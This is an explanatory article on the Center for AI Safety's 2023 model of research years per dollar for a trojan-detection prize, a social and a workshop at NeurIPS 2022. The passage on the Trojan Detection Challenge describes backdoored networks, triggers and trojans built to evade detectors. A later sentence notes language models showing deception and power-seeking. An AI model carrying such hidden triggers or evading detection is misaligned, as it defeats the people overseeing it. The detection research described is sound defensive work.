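# The Center for AI Safety's 2023 cost-effectiveness model of AI safety programs for professional researchers

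## What did CAIS try to measure, and for which programs?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that works to prevent large-scale harm from artificial intelligence. In July 2023 it published a cost-effectiveness model of three programs for professional researchers in machine learning (ML), the technique behind current AI systems. The programs were a prize competition, a social gathering and a workshop, all part of the same conference in late 2022. CAIS built the model to estimate how much extra AI safety research each program produced per dollar.

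The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), directed by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, does safety research, builds up the field of safety researchers, and advocates for safety standards, according to its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*. Field-building means increasing the number, skill or focus of people in a research field, rather than doing the research itself. CAIS does this because AI safety is too big a problem for any single laboratory, according to its page *CAIS Field Building*. It therefore runs workshops, competitions, social events and fellowships, and offers online courses.

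These programs are hard to compare. Paying a scientist's salary makes a large, visible change to one person's work for a year, while a workshop makes, at best, a small and unseen change to what a few hundred people do for years afterward. Yet both compete for the same money. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended a single grant of $1,433,000 to CAIS that supported a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop on adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them) and prizes for safety competitions at the 2022 conference. Dividing a sum like that requires judging how much a prize is worth relative to a fellowship, whether or not a formula is used.

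CAIS hoped an explicit model would help it see which assumptions its opinion of a program depended on, which questions were most worth researching, how large a program should be, and how to split a budget among several programs. It also hoped that organizations that disagreed could trace the disagreement to a particular number. Cost-effectiveness analysis has long been central to effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. CAIS suspected that few people in the movement applied it to AI safety, partly because the effects are harder to estimate there than in global development or animal welfare.

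### The posts and the code

CAIS published the work on July 10, 2023 in three posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. The first post introduces the method and the unit of measurement. The second evaluates programs for students, and the third, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*, evaluates the programs for working researchers. CAIS wrote that it had commissioned the models to support its own decisions, that readers should not take the numbers out of context, and that it did not necessarily endorse them fully. Hendrycks gave high-level guidance early on and made a few sanity checks later.

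The code repository, Center for AI Safety's *AI safety cost-effectiveness*, lists seven evaluated programs, three for professionals and four for students. The student programs are the Atlas Fellowship for high-school students, a summer course for undergraduates, a student group at a top university, and research stipends for undergraduates. CAIS did not model its Philosophy Fellowship, a seven-month program for a dozen academic philosophers. The code is public under the MIT license, which lets anyone reuse and change it. CAIS invited other organizations to adapt it and urged people with different views to propose their own quantitative models.

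### The three events

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the main annual meetings in machine learning. In 2022 it ran for a week in person in New Orleans and then for a week online. CAIS evaluated its three events as if they had not happened yet, treating costs and attendance as uncertain, but it based many of its estimates on what actually happened.

The Trojan Detection Challenge was the prize competition. A trojan is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model and that stays dormant until a trigger appears. For example, a network might read handwritten digits correctly but answer "8" whenever a small patch appears in a corner of the image. The official site, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), posed the question of how hard it is to detect hidden functionality "that is trying to stay hidden". It also linked the problem to worries about future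 AI, describing a trojaned network as the closest present-day analogue to a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop.

The Trojan Detection Challenge opened registration on July 8, 2022 and ended on November 4. Entrants could build detectors that distinguished trojaned networks from clean ones, work out what a known trojan did and what triggered it, or build trojans that evaded existing detectors. A final round tested the detectors on evasive trojans that one of the teams had devised. According to the challenge's *Prizes* (2022), the prize pool was $50,000, and awards ranged from $10,000 for the best detector to $500 for third place in the final round.

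*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that 193 teams joined and 70 of them made a total of 1,210 submissions. The organizers scored detectors by the chance that they would rate a randomly chosen trojaned network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The results surprised them. The best existing method scored 73.7% on the main test set, and the winning team scored 99.98%. Teams did much less well at reconstructing the trigger itself, though they still improved a good deal on earlier methods.

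The second event, the NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop, followed the usual academic format. Most AI research appears at conferences, which also host independently run workshops where researchers in a particular subfield submit papers and present the accepted ones. The ML Safety workshop was one of 63 that NeurIPS accepted from 106 proposals (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops*), and it took place online on December 9. It covered robustness, monitoring models for unexpected behavior, alignment (getting systems to pursue what people actually value) and using ML to address wider risks such as cyberattacks.

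Hendrycks, posting on the forum as Dan H (2022), also announced $100,000 in prizes, which were less usual. He believed the workshop was the first at a top ML conference to discuss existential risk explicitly, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Half the money was for the best papers and half was for authors who explained how their work bore on existential risk. To win from the second half, authors had to engage with existing arguments about such risks or with strategies for reducing them. The prizes were therefore meant to encourage researchers to think about existential risk as well as to write papers, which matters for what the model could and could not measure.

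The NeurIPS ML Safety Social was much smaller than the other two programs. CAIS put its budget at $5,200, against $65,000 for the competition and $110,000 for the workshop. *ML Safety NeurIPS Social* (Krueger, Lummis and Clymer, 2022) invited anyone working on or interested in AI safety to a "semi-structured social meetup" at the convention center. It suggested topics such as model interpretability and AI governance, and encouraged people to book one-on-one meetings through the conference app. The event had no papers or prizes. The Center for AI Safety (2023) counted roughly 300 researchers at each of two similar socials the following year.

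### The quality-adjusted research year

CAIS defined a unit called the quality-adjusted research year (QARY) to compare a competition, a workshop and a social event on one scale. The unit resembles the quality-adjusted life year, which health economists use to compare treatments for different diseases. One QARY is a year of research that meets seven conditions, and work that departs from any of them counts for more or less than a full unit.

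1. The year contains 2,000 hours of research, or 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. Someone who spends half of those hours teaching contributes half a year.
2. A research scientist does the work. CAIS counts an hour from a research engineer as less than an hour from a scientist, and an hour from a professor as more.
3. The researcher has average ability for the ML research community. If a funder would give up two hours of an average scientist's time for one hour of a particular person's, that person's work counts double.
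4. The topic is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. CAIS rates trojan research ten times as relevant, so a year of it counts as ten, while a year on a topic with no bearing on safety counts as zero.
5. The researcher is at peak productivity. A beginner who gets half as much done as they will in their best years earns half the credit.
6. The work happens now. CAIS takes 20% off for a year's delay, so a year of research that starts next year counts as 0.8.
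7. The researcher stays in AI. If there is a 30% chance that someone will have left the profession by 2030, their expected research for that year shrinks by 30%.

The model multiplies these adjustments together. An average scientist at peak productivity who spends all of next year on trojans, and is certain to stay in the field, produces 10 × 0.8 = 8 QARYs. A total of 100 QARYs therefore need not represent 100 calendar years of research. A program's score is the expected QARYs with the program minus the expected QARYs without it, so a researcher who would have worked on trojans anyway adds nothing to the score by doing so.

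CAIS defines three of the weights (researcher type, ability and relevance) as the rates at which it would trade an hour of one kind of labor for an hour of another. Evidence can inform these rates, but they still express the evaluator's values, so an evaluator with other priorities could run the same code and get quite different totals.

### Why CAIS counted research years

The programs ultimately aim to make a catastrophe less likely, so CAIS could have tried to estimate that effect directly. Such estimates are often given in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of existential risk. CAIS agreed that this measure would make programs easier to compare, including programs unrelated to research, but objected that it would need strong assumptions about how research leads to safety. The components of a QARY are easier to measure. An organizer can count the people who came, ask what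 they work on, and check again a year later. Organizers can also influence those quantities, for instance by choosing a different prize topic, and learn fairly soon whether the change worked.

This is a good reason for the choice, though the relevance weight brings back some of the difficulty. Treating a year of research on trojans as worth ten years on adversarial robustness requires a judgment about how much each topic contributes to safety. CAIS didn't have to state how much risk a research year removes, but it still had to state how the topics compare, which organizers can't determine by counting people.

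CAIS conceded that QARYs are a narrow unit. They count only research, so the work of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders implicitly has no value. A funder can't use them to choose between a workshop and a policy campaign. As partial remedies, CAIS suggested setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, or building a further model that estimates how QARYs affect some later outcome.

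QARYs measure research effort, weighted by quality, and do not count discoveries. The Trojan Detection Challenge would have produced the same number of QARYs even if no team had beaten the existing detectors, as long as the entrants had worked the same hours and gone on to the same later work. CAIS acknowledged a version of this problem, noting that a measure of output, such as highly cited papers, might suit research laboratories better.

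The models also leave out effects that can't be assigned to a single program or participant. CAIS listed interactions between programs, threshold effects and diffuse effects, and warned that any of them could turn out to be crucial. The three events could have interacted, since they were all part of one conference, and a single issue of the ML Safety Newsletter (2022) advertised both the workshop's prizes and the Trojan competition. A researcher could have entered the competition, submitted a paper to the workshop and met a future co-author at the social, yet the model treats each event separately. A threshold effect would occur if a topic became respectable only once enough people were publishing on it, so that the last few recruits mattered far more than the first. The workshop's awards for discussing existential risk were probably meant in part to have a diffuse effect, by changing what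 ML researchers in general feel able to write about, including those who never attended.

### Where the inputs came from

CAIS called the analysis a starting point for discussion and said that the models should support its strategic decisions without determining them. A program with a low score could still belong in a portfolio. CAIS described most of the assumptions in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* as "first-pass guesses", made second-hand after "a short moment of thought". It then adjusted them ad hoc to make them consistent with one another and to reconcile its staff's beliefs with those of outside practitioners. It also redefined some parameters after the practitioners had given their answers.

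CAIS used the same process to estimate how each program changed people's research. It asked practitioners which topics they thought participants worked on and how the program might have shifted the mix of topics, then adjusted the replies for consistency. It admitted that this was not a robust way to estimate such an important quantity. It recommended that future assessments compare participants' research records before and after a program with those of a control group.

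## How does the model turn an event into research years?

CAIS put the practitioners' guesses into a single formula, which estimates how many QARYs one participant produces in the 60 years after a program starts:

Q = S × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ L(t) × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × K(t) dt

S is the participant's scientist-equivalence, the weight for their type of researcher. A is their ability. Inside the integral, L is the share of a full working year that they spend on research, R is the relevance of their topic, P is their productivity compared with its peak, D is the discount for delay, and K is the probability that they still work in AI. The integral adds up the product of these five quantities over the 60 years. S and A are outside it because CAIS treats them as constant over a career.

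CAIS runs the formula for each kind of participant with and without the program, and the difference is the benefit per person. It multiplies that benefit by the number of people of that kind, then adds the results for all kinds to get the program's total benefit. CAIS then divides the total by the program's cost in millions of dollars.

The code keeps two sets of assumptions, one for the world with the program and one for the world without it. According to *Parameters*, a guide in the code repository, the second set starts as a copy of the first, and the modeler then overwrites the values that the program would change. A program can therefore have a benefit in the model only if someone has entered different values for the two worlds. For the three conference events, the important difference is in R, the relevance of what people work on.

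### A toy case

CAIS introduces the calculation with a hypothetical program that spends $100,000 on 100 research scientists of average ability, who will all work at peak productivity for the next 60 years. Nobody leaves the field, and CAIS does not discount work done later. Without the program, everyone works on topics irrelevant to safety. With it, each person has a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness, which has a relevance of 1.

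Each participant then produces 1 × 1 × 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs with the program and none without it. A hundred participants produce 60 QARYs at a cost of $100,000, or 600 QARYs per $1 million.

The 1% could mean that one of the hundred researchers changes field permanently, or that all hundred spend 1% of their time on the new topic. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it multiplies relevance by time and adds up the results. This is useful for evaluating a conference event, because an organizer has little idea whether a few people changed their research a lot or many changed it slightly.

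CAIS then replaces the toy assumptions with more realistic ones in four stages. The table shows QARYs per $1 million after each stage, with the program's total QARYs in parentheses. The figures come from *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*.

| Assumptions made realistic so far | Trojan Detection Challenge | ML Safety Social | ML Safety Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
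| Costs and number of participants | 1,800 (120) | 34,000 (180) | 3,100 (340) |
| + type of researcher | 690 (45) | 77,000 (400) | 6,500 (710) |
| + ability and relevance | 5,500 (360) | 394,000 (2,100) | 47,000 (5,200) |
| + productivity, retention and discounting | 390 (26) | 29,000 (150) | 3,300 (360) |

Only the bottom row is CAIS's estimate. The rows above it still use some of the toy assumptions, so the 394,000 for the social, for example, is an intermediate step in the calculation.

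### Costs and participants

CAIS splits each budget into fixed costs, which stay the same however many people take part, and variable costs, which grow with the number of participants. Designing the trojan competition is a fixed cost, while judging workshop entries is a variable one.

| | Trojan Detection Challenge | ML Safety Social | ML Safety Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | $12,000 | $2,700 | $6,200 |
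| Variable costs | $53,000 | $2,600 | $104,000 |
| of which prizes | $50,000 | none | $100,000 |
| of which the event itself | none | $2,400 | $520 |

The small remainder of the variable costs pays for staff time. Prizes account for most of the budget for the competition and the workshop. About half of the social's budget goes to fixed costs, which don't depend on the number of guests.

Since CAIS evaluated the programs as if they had yet to happen, it also had to allow for spending above or below the target. The code subtracts the average fixed cost from the target budget and uses average wages to convert the remainder into expected hours of staff time. It then draws the actual hours at random from a gamma distribution, which spreads positive values around the expected number, and adds up the resulting costs. The published figures are averages over many draws.

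CAIS divides participants into "contenders", who submit something to a competition or workshop, and "attendees", who only come to an event. Authors who present at the workshop count only as contenders, to prevent double counting. For attendees, CAIS roughly estimated how many people stayed at the social for more than five minutes or watched at least one complete presentation at the workshop.

The number of attendees depends on the event budget and on how many people each $1,000 can support. The number of contenders depends on how much each person can expect to win, which in turn depends on how many people enter. CAIS therefore looks for the number of entrants at which the two are consistent, called a fixed point. For example, if 100 people entered for the competition's $50,000, each could expect $500 on average. The guess of 100 is too low if an expected $500 would attract more people than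 that, and too high if it would attract fewer. CAIS's results imply about 200 contenders, each with an expected award of $250. That is roughly three people for each of the 70 teams that made a submission.

CAIS informally chose the curve for how strongly researchers respond to prize money, so that the model would match practitioners' answers about turnout at the default budget. It did not measure that response. The turnout figures for the three real events are therefore largely inputs to the model. The fixed point matters more for estimating the effect of a larger or smaller prize.

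At this stage, CAIS still credits each participant with 0.6 QARYs, as in the toy case. Dividing the totals in the table's top row by 0.6 therefore gives the number of participants, which is about 200 for the competition, 300 for the social and 570 for the workshop. The social is already far ahead in QARYs per dollar, since it reaches more people than the competition for less than a tenth of the money.

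### Weights for different researchers

The participants included research scientists, professors, research engineers and PhD students. CAIS gives an hour of a scientist's research a weight of 1, a professor's 10, and an engineer's or a PhD student's 0.1.

A PhD student's weight rises after graduation, when the student may become a scientist, a professor or an engineer. CAIS multiplies the probability of each outcome by the weight of that job and adds the results, which gives an expected weight of about 0.67. Professorships can account for much of this even though few graduates get one, because a 5% chance of a job with a weight of 10 would contribute 0.5. CAIS's assumed chance of a professorship can be no higher than about 6.7%, since a higher chance would push the expected weight above 0.67.

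CAIS uses the same weights in its companion post, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. A reply to readers there defended the tenfold gap between scientists and PhD students on the grounds that few people become scientists and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations. Citations can be checked, but they measure influence within the field and are weak evidence of how much an hour of someone's work contributes to safety.

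The weights more than double the estimates for the social and the workshop, but they cut the competition's estimate by more than half because many of its entrants were engineers. At the social, the total rises from 180 to 400 QARYs, so the average attendee has a weight of about 2.2. Everyone except the professors has a weight between 0.1 and 1. To produce that average, professors must make up between 14% and 21% of the attendees and account for at least 60% of the total weight, so CAIS's estimate for the social is mostly an estimate of what a few dozen professors did afterward.

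### Ability and relevance

CAIS sets ability to 1, the average for the ML research community, for every participant in the three events. It reasons that the events did not select people, so a bigger budget would bring in more participants of the same ability. In the student models, ability ranges from about 0.9 for undergraduates on the summer course to about 1.5 for PhD students in a university group.

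Relevance changes the estimates much more. CAIS now replaces the toy case's gain of 0.01, which it had used for every program, with a separate estimate for each event.

For the Trojan Detection Challenge, CAIS assumed that the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered were 50% likely to be working already on trojan research with a relevance of 10, and 50% likely to be working on topics with a relevance of 0.1. The average relevance of their work without the competition is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05.

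CAIS then assumed that the competition redirected 2% of these people's later research to trojans:

0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10 = 5.149

This is the 5.15 that CAIS reports, a gain of about 0.1. The calculation takes the 2% evenly from all of the entrants' research, half of which was already on trojans, so only about 1% of their research moves from a topic with little relevance to a highly relevant one. If the whole 2% had come from the less relevant topics, the gain would have been about 0.2.

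Entrants also had to work on trojans during the competition, which briefly raised the relevance of their work from 5.05 to 10. If a scientist worked on an entry full-time for two weeks, or 0.04 of a year, the competition would produce 0.04 × 4.95, or about 0.2 QARYs. A gain of 0.099 that lasts 60 years is worth about 5.9 QARYs before discounting, so most of the competition's estimated benefit comes from what people did after it ended. Engineers are an exception, because CAIS assumed that they went back to what they would have done anyway.

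For the workshop, CAIS assumed that authors wrote papers about as relevant as the ones they would have written otherwise, so all of the benefit comes from a small shift in their later research. CAIS thought the awards for discussing existential risk had plausibly contributed to this shift. It assumed an even smaller shift among people who only attended the workshop or the social.

Comparing the second and third rows of the table gives the average gains. The social's total rises from 400 to 2,100 QARYs when its own gain replaces the toy case's 0.01, so that gain must be about 0.05. The same arithmetic gives about 0.07 for the workshop and 0.08 for the competition. The competition's average is below 0.099, presumably because it includes the engineers.

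This stage multiplies all three estimates by roughly the same factor, between five and eight. The estimates are highest at this point because CAIS still counts a slight change in someone's research at full value for 60 years.

### Productivity, retention and delay

In the last stage, CAIS varies productivity over a career, accounts for people leaving AI, and discounts later research by 20% a year. It uses nearly the same curves for all three programs, and the curves differ between types of researcher to reflect their ages. In replies to readers of the student post, CAIS put scientists very close to their peak productivity and students midway through a PhD at about half of theirs.

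All three estimates fall by a factor of about 14, and the discount is responsible for nearly all of it. With a 20% discount, research done five years from now is worth 33% of research done today. After ten years the figure is 11%, and after twenty it is about 1%. Adding up these values over the full 60 years gives

∫₀⁶⁰ 0.8ᵗ dt = (1 − 0.8⁶⁰) / −ln 0.8 ≈ 4.5 years

A steady change in someone's research that lasts 60 years is therefore worth as much as 4.5 years of the same change at today's value. Because the discount alone shrinks the total more than thirteenfold, productivity and retention can account for little of the overall reduction. Retention in particular could hardly have mattered much, because the work lost when a researcher leaves AI after twenty years is already almost worthless under the discount.

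The 60-year horizon has little effect on the result, because about two-thirds of the discounted value falls in the first five years and almost 90% in the first ten. A mid-career professor won't do research for another 60 years, but cutting the horizon to 30 would leave the result practically unchanged. The result depends much more on whether the shift in someone's research lasts through those first few years. If the shift faded after two years, only about a third of the value would remain.

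The discount reduces the estimates for the three events almost equally because each event begins to affect research straight away. It reduces the estimates for all four of CAIS's student programs by more. The estimate for the university group, which included PhD students, falls by a factor of about 20, while the estimate for the Atlas Fellowship for high-school students falls by a factor of about 70 because its participants would not start doing research for years.

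### Reconstructing the social's score by hand

The calculation below is a simplified reconstruction that CAIS did not publish. It takes a few multiplications and comes close to CAIS's published result for the social. Two of its inputs come from a reader who ran the code and posted the results in a comment on *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*. The reader found about 310 attendees with a combined weight of 680 scientist-equivalents, and an average research relevance that rose from 0.206 without the social to 0.2574 with it.

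1. The gain in relevance is 0.2574 − 0.206 = 0.0514.
2. Over 60 years without discounting, 680 scientist-equivalents produce 680 × 0.0514 × 60 ≈ 2,100 extra QARYs. This matches the figure in the third row of the table.
3. Replacing the 60 years with the 4.5 that remain after discounting gives 680 × 0.0514 × 4.5 ≈ 157 QARYs. CAIS published 150.
4. Dividing the published 150 QARYs by the cost of $5,200, or $0.0052 million, gives about 29,000 QARYs per $1 million.

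The reconstruction comes out about 5% too high. It leaves out productivity and retention, both of which would lower the result, and it gives each attendee a constant weight, although a PhD student's weight increases at graduation. Rounding could also account for some of the gap.

The gain of 0.0514 is what CAIS would credit if every attendee spent about ten of their 2,000 research hours a year on trojans instead of a topic with no relevance to safety, and kept this up indefinitely. It would also be the average gain if one or two of the 310 attendees, with typical weights, switched completely to trojans and nobody else changed anything. Because the formula only multiplies, an error in this number changes the result by the same proportion. If the true shift were five hours a year, the estimate for the social would be about 14,000 QARYs per $1 million, and if it were one hour, about 2,800.

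## What did the model find, and what drives the ranking?

CAIS estimated that all three events produced more research per dollar than paying a talented researcher to work on trojans. The table gives the results from *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*. It also includes four hypothetical programs: two variants of the events (a prize on a different topic and a workshop with smaller awards) and two salary grants that served as baselines. The last column divides each score by 170, the score of the scientist baseline.

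| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M | Multiple of scientist baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 | 170 |
| Power aversion prize (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 | 58 |
| Cheaper workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 | 41 |
| ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 | 19 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 | 2.3 |
| Baseline: one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 | 1 |
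| Baseline: one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 | 0.2 |

### The baselines

In the scientist baseline, a funder spends $500,000 so that one research scientist works on trojans for a year instead of on a topic with no relevance to safety. CAIS assumes the funder can pick someone with ten times the ability of the average ML researcher. Trojans have a relevance of 10, so the year is worth 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs before any other adjustment. The published figure is 84 because of delay and productivity, according to a reply to readers of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which uses the same baselines. Work spread evenly over the coming year is worth about 0.9 times as much as the same work done today, which reduces 100 to 90, and the scientist is slightly below peak productivity.

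For the PhD student, the same reply gave a rough calculation:

100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 12.5

The 100 is again ability times relevance. The other factors are the student's productivity, the weight for a PhD student, the five years of funding and the average discount over those years. According to the reply, correcting the rough numbers would give 8.4, close to the published 8.7. The discount in this sketch is too steep, since a 20% rate gives an average multiplier of about 0.6 over five years. Reaching 8.7 therefore requires the remaining adjustments (mostly productivity) to average about 0.3, which is plausible for someone who starts as a beginner.

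The baselines use generous values for ability. The figure for a scientist assumes ten times the ability of event participants, who have an ability of 1. With the same ability as participants, the scientist would produce only 8.4 QARYs (17 per $1 million) rather than the published 84. One reader searched the parameter files, found every ability value set to 1, and asked where the tenfold figure came from.

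The assumptions about duration are much less favorable to the grant. CAIS assumes that the grant's benefit ends when the funding stops, but it counts the effect of an evening at a social for 60 years. A scientist who has spent a year on trojans has gained knowledge and perhaps co-authors in the area, so some scientists would probably continue. If the scientist stayed with trojans permanently, the grant would produce about 420 QARYs, or 840 per $1 million, which is more than twice the competition's score. A one-in-three chance of staying would bring the grant level with the competition, though still far behind the workshop and the social.

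### Why the events come out ahead

CAIS considered cost per participant the most important reason for the gap. The first row below gives its rounded figures, and the other two are calculated from its published totals.

| | Trojan Detection Challenge | ML Safety Social | ML Safety Workshop | Scientist baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per participant | $300 | $15 | $200 | $500,000 |
| Average weight for type of researcher | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1 |
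| QARYs per participant | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 84 |

The scientist produces about 170 times as many QARYs as a guest at the social, but costs roughly 30,000 times as much. The scientist's ability is ten times higher, and the change in relevance is 10 for the grant and about 0.05 for the social, a ratio of 200. Together these would make the scientist 2,000 times as productive as a guest. The gap is smaller because the guest's change is worth 4.5 years after discounting, against 0.9 for the grant, and because the professors at the social raise the average guest's weight to 2.2. Dividing 2,000 by 5 and then by 2.2 gives about 180, close to the 170 in CAIS's totals.

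Cost also explains why the social ranks above the workshop. A workshop participant produces slightly more than a guest at the social but costs more than ten times as much, mainly because of the workshop's $100,000 in awards. The workshop ranks above the competition mainly because it drew professors, while the competition drew engineers, so its participants' average weight is over five times as high. They also cost somewhat less each.

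### What an extra dollar buys

The scores in the results table are averages over a whole budget. A funder deciding whether to add money needs to know the return on the next dollar, which can be much lower.

The hypothetical cheaper workshop, which is the real one with $25,000 in awards instead of $100,000, shows the difference. Cutting $75,000 loses about 110 of the 360 QARYs, so that money produces about 1,500 QARYs per $1 million. This is less than half the workshop's average and about a fifth of the rate for the first $35,000. It is still between eight and nine times the scientist baseline, so on CAIS's numbers the larger awards were a better use of money than a scientist's salary, but a worse one than a prize on power aversion. The model includes only the awards' effect on the number of participants. If bigger awards also led authors to analyze existential risk more carefully, the extra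 $75,000 achieved more than the model shows.

The social has the highest average cost-effectiveness and the least room to grow. Krueger and colleagues held it in a single room of the convention center. Once everyone at the conference who might be interested has come, more money buys better food but attracts few additional researchers. At about $17 a head, spending $1 million on socials would require almost 58,000 guests, so nobody could achieve the score of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million at that scale. An organizer could hold socials at other conferences, and CAIS mentioned repeating programs this way as another route to scale but did not model it.

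CAIS plotted how each program's benefit might grow with its budget, and the social scaled worse than both the workshop and the hypothetical prize. It concluded that a funder with a sizable budget would probably want to run several programs at once. Because these curves were informal guesses, CAIS advised "healthy skepticism" about any result for budgets other than the defaults.

In the model, changing a prize's topic has a larger effect than changing its size. The power aversion prize copies the Trojan Detection Challenge with $15,000 less in awards, but asks entrants to work on making AI systems avoid seeking power, which CAIS gives a relevance of 100. As before, 2% of later research shifts to the prize's topic. CAIS attributed a tenfold increase in benefit to the new topic, but the new prize's 490 QARYs are about 19 times the trojan competition's 26. The rest of the increase is probably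 because half of the trojan competition's relevant entrants already worked on trojans, which halved the effect of its 2% shift. If hardly anyone entering the new prize already worked on power aversion, the same shift would raise average relevance by about 2, or 20 times as much as the trojan competition did.

The prize's high score depends on CAIS's judgment that power aversion is 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It also depends on the assumption that organizers could design a contest on power aversion that attracts entrants as readily as one on trojan detection, where a detector's answers are easy to score.

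### The robustness tests

CAIS tested the estimates by changing groups of inputs. It widened and narrowed the gaps between the weights for scientists and other researchers by a factor of about 3.2. It also changed team size, the hours teams spent on each entry, and the numbers of senior and junior participants, each by a factor of about 1.8. Finally, it raised and lowered the hours staff spent on a program by a factor of 1.8 and their wages by a factor of 1.3.

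The results for the competition and the workshop were "somewhat stable" on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling looks the same size. This gives more confidence in the order of the three events, each of which scores nearly nine times as much as the next, than in the competition's lead over the scientist baseline. Errors no larger than the ones CAIS was testing could eliminate that margin of 2.3.

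The social was less stable, because higher labor costs could leave no money for guests. If staff hours rise by a factor of 1.8 and wages by a factor of 1.3, labor costs rise about 2.4-fold. If the $2,700 in fixed costs were all staff time, they would then come to about $6,400, which is more than the entire budget. This happens mostly because the model holds a very small budget fixed. A real organizer would ask for a couple of thousand dollars more, and the social would still score far above the workshop.

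Relevance had a much larger effect than any of these inputs. CAIS ran a separate test in which everyone starts on irrelevant topics and some fraction moves to a topic with a relevance of 10, and found that two plausible views about relevance could produce final estimates more than a thousandfold apart. The ranking of the events stays the same if the same error affects all of them, but it could change if, say, workshops redirect far more research than socials do.

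### The discount rate

CAIS based its 20% discount on how research fields grow. New subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially at first, so an early researcher joins a more neglected topic and has more influence over its direction. For example, CAIS thought that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a network performs, might have had 20% more researchers by 2023 if it had started a year earlier. CAIS considered even 30% plausible, and noted that a shorter wait for powerful AI would also favor a higher rate.

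The opposing view is that the most useful safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts, which only come later. The discount on later research should then be small, or even negative, in which case later research would be worth more than earlier research. CAIS replied that advanced AI will probably grow out of deep learning, particularly large language models, so present systems are useful small-scale versions of future ones. Language models already showed some forms of deception and power-seeking in 2023, and CAIS expected work on benchmarks and evaluations to remain useful even if the underlying technology changed. It conceded that better models would make some safety research more relevant.

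The growth argument works well for a field's first few years. It is a weaker reason to apply the same 20% to every year for six decades, since no field grows exponentially for that long. It also fits a new agenda better than an established one such as adversarial robustness.

The discount rate hardly affects how the three events compare with one another, but it matters more when comparing them with the baselines, whose benefits end sooner. With career changes excluded, a 30% discount rate would lower the social's margin over the scientist from about 170 to 110, and a 10% rate would raise it to about 340.

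The discount matters most in comparing these events with CAIS's programs for students, which pay off later:

| Student program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

Atlas scores lowest mainly because it spent so much on each participant. It also had aims beyond research, which QARYs don't measure. CAIS thought the summer course barely changed what its students would later work on, which lowered the course's score.

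Only the stipends beat the scientist baseline, and they fall just short of the Trojan Detection Challenge's 390 QARYs per $1 million. That order depends on the final adjustments for productivity, retention and delay. Before CAIS made them, the stipends stood at 18,000 and the competition at 5,500. At a 20% annual discount, a year of work by a student who will start doing research in eight years counts as 0.17 of a year today. Someone who thought research became 20% more valuable each year would count it as 4.3. Two funders who disagreed only about this rate could reasonably disagree about whether to support students or professionals.

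### Does AI's share of research upset the 60-year horizon?

The model assumes that people will go on doing research for 60 years much as they did in 2022. AI systems have since taken on more of this work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that, without human help, agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

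The discount puts about 59% of a lasting change's value in the first four years and 89% in the first ten. The events took place in late 2022, so most of the research that CAIS credited to them should have happened by the end of 2026. Even if human research became worthless then, the estimates would fall by no more than about 41%. After a fall that large, the social would score about 17,000 QARYs per $1 million, the workshop 1,900 and the competition 230. The order would be the same, and all three would still score above the scientist baseline.

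Human research still has value, and people still make many of the decisions that the events were meant to influence. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. When developing a specific research question, the scientists typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. If people choose the questions and AI does more of the work, redirecting one researcher could matter more than it did in 2022. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, and a researcher who switches to a safety topic presumably takes that spending along. However, Liao and colleagues also found that scientists exploring broader directions often asked the AI what to investigate. Conversations at a conference are likely to have less influence on researchers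 who rely more on the AI's suggestions.

Time saved by AI also complicates the use of QARYs as a unit. The scientists surveyed in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), more than 600 in all, reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. QARYs include the extra hours but not any increase in what a researcher gets done per hour. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a heavy demand for checking AI output, so human time was still scarce in at least some parts of the research process.

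The horizon is a bigger problem for the student programs. A 17-year-old who attended the Atlas Fellowship in 2023 would be about 20 at the end of 2026 and years away from finishing a PhD, so nearly all the research CAIS credited to that student would have to happen alongside much more capable AI.

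## Do the decisive assumptions hold up?

The input with the least evidence behind it is how much an event changes what people later work on. CAIS obtained it by asking practitioners, and every score rises or falls in proportion to it.

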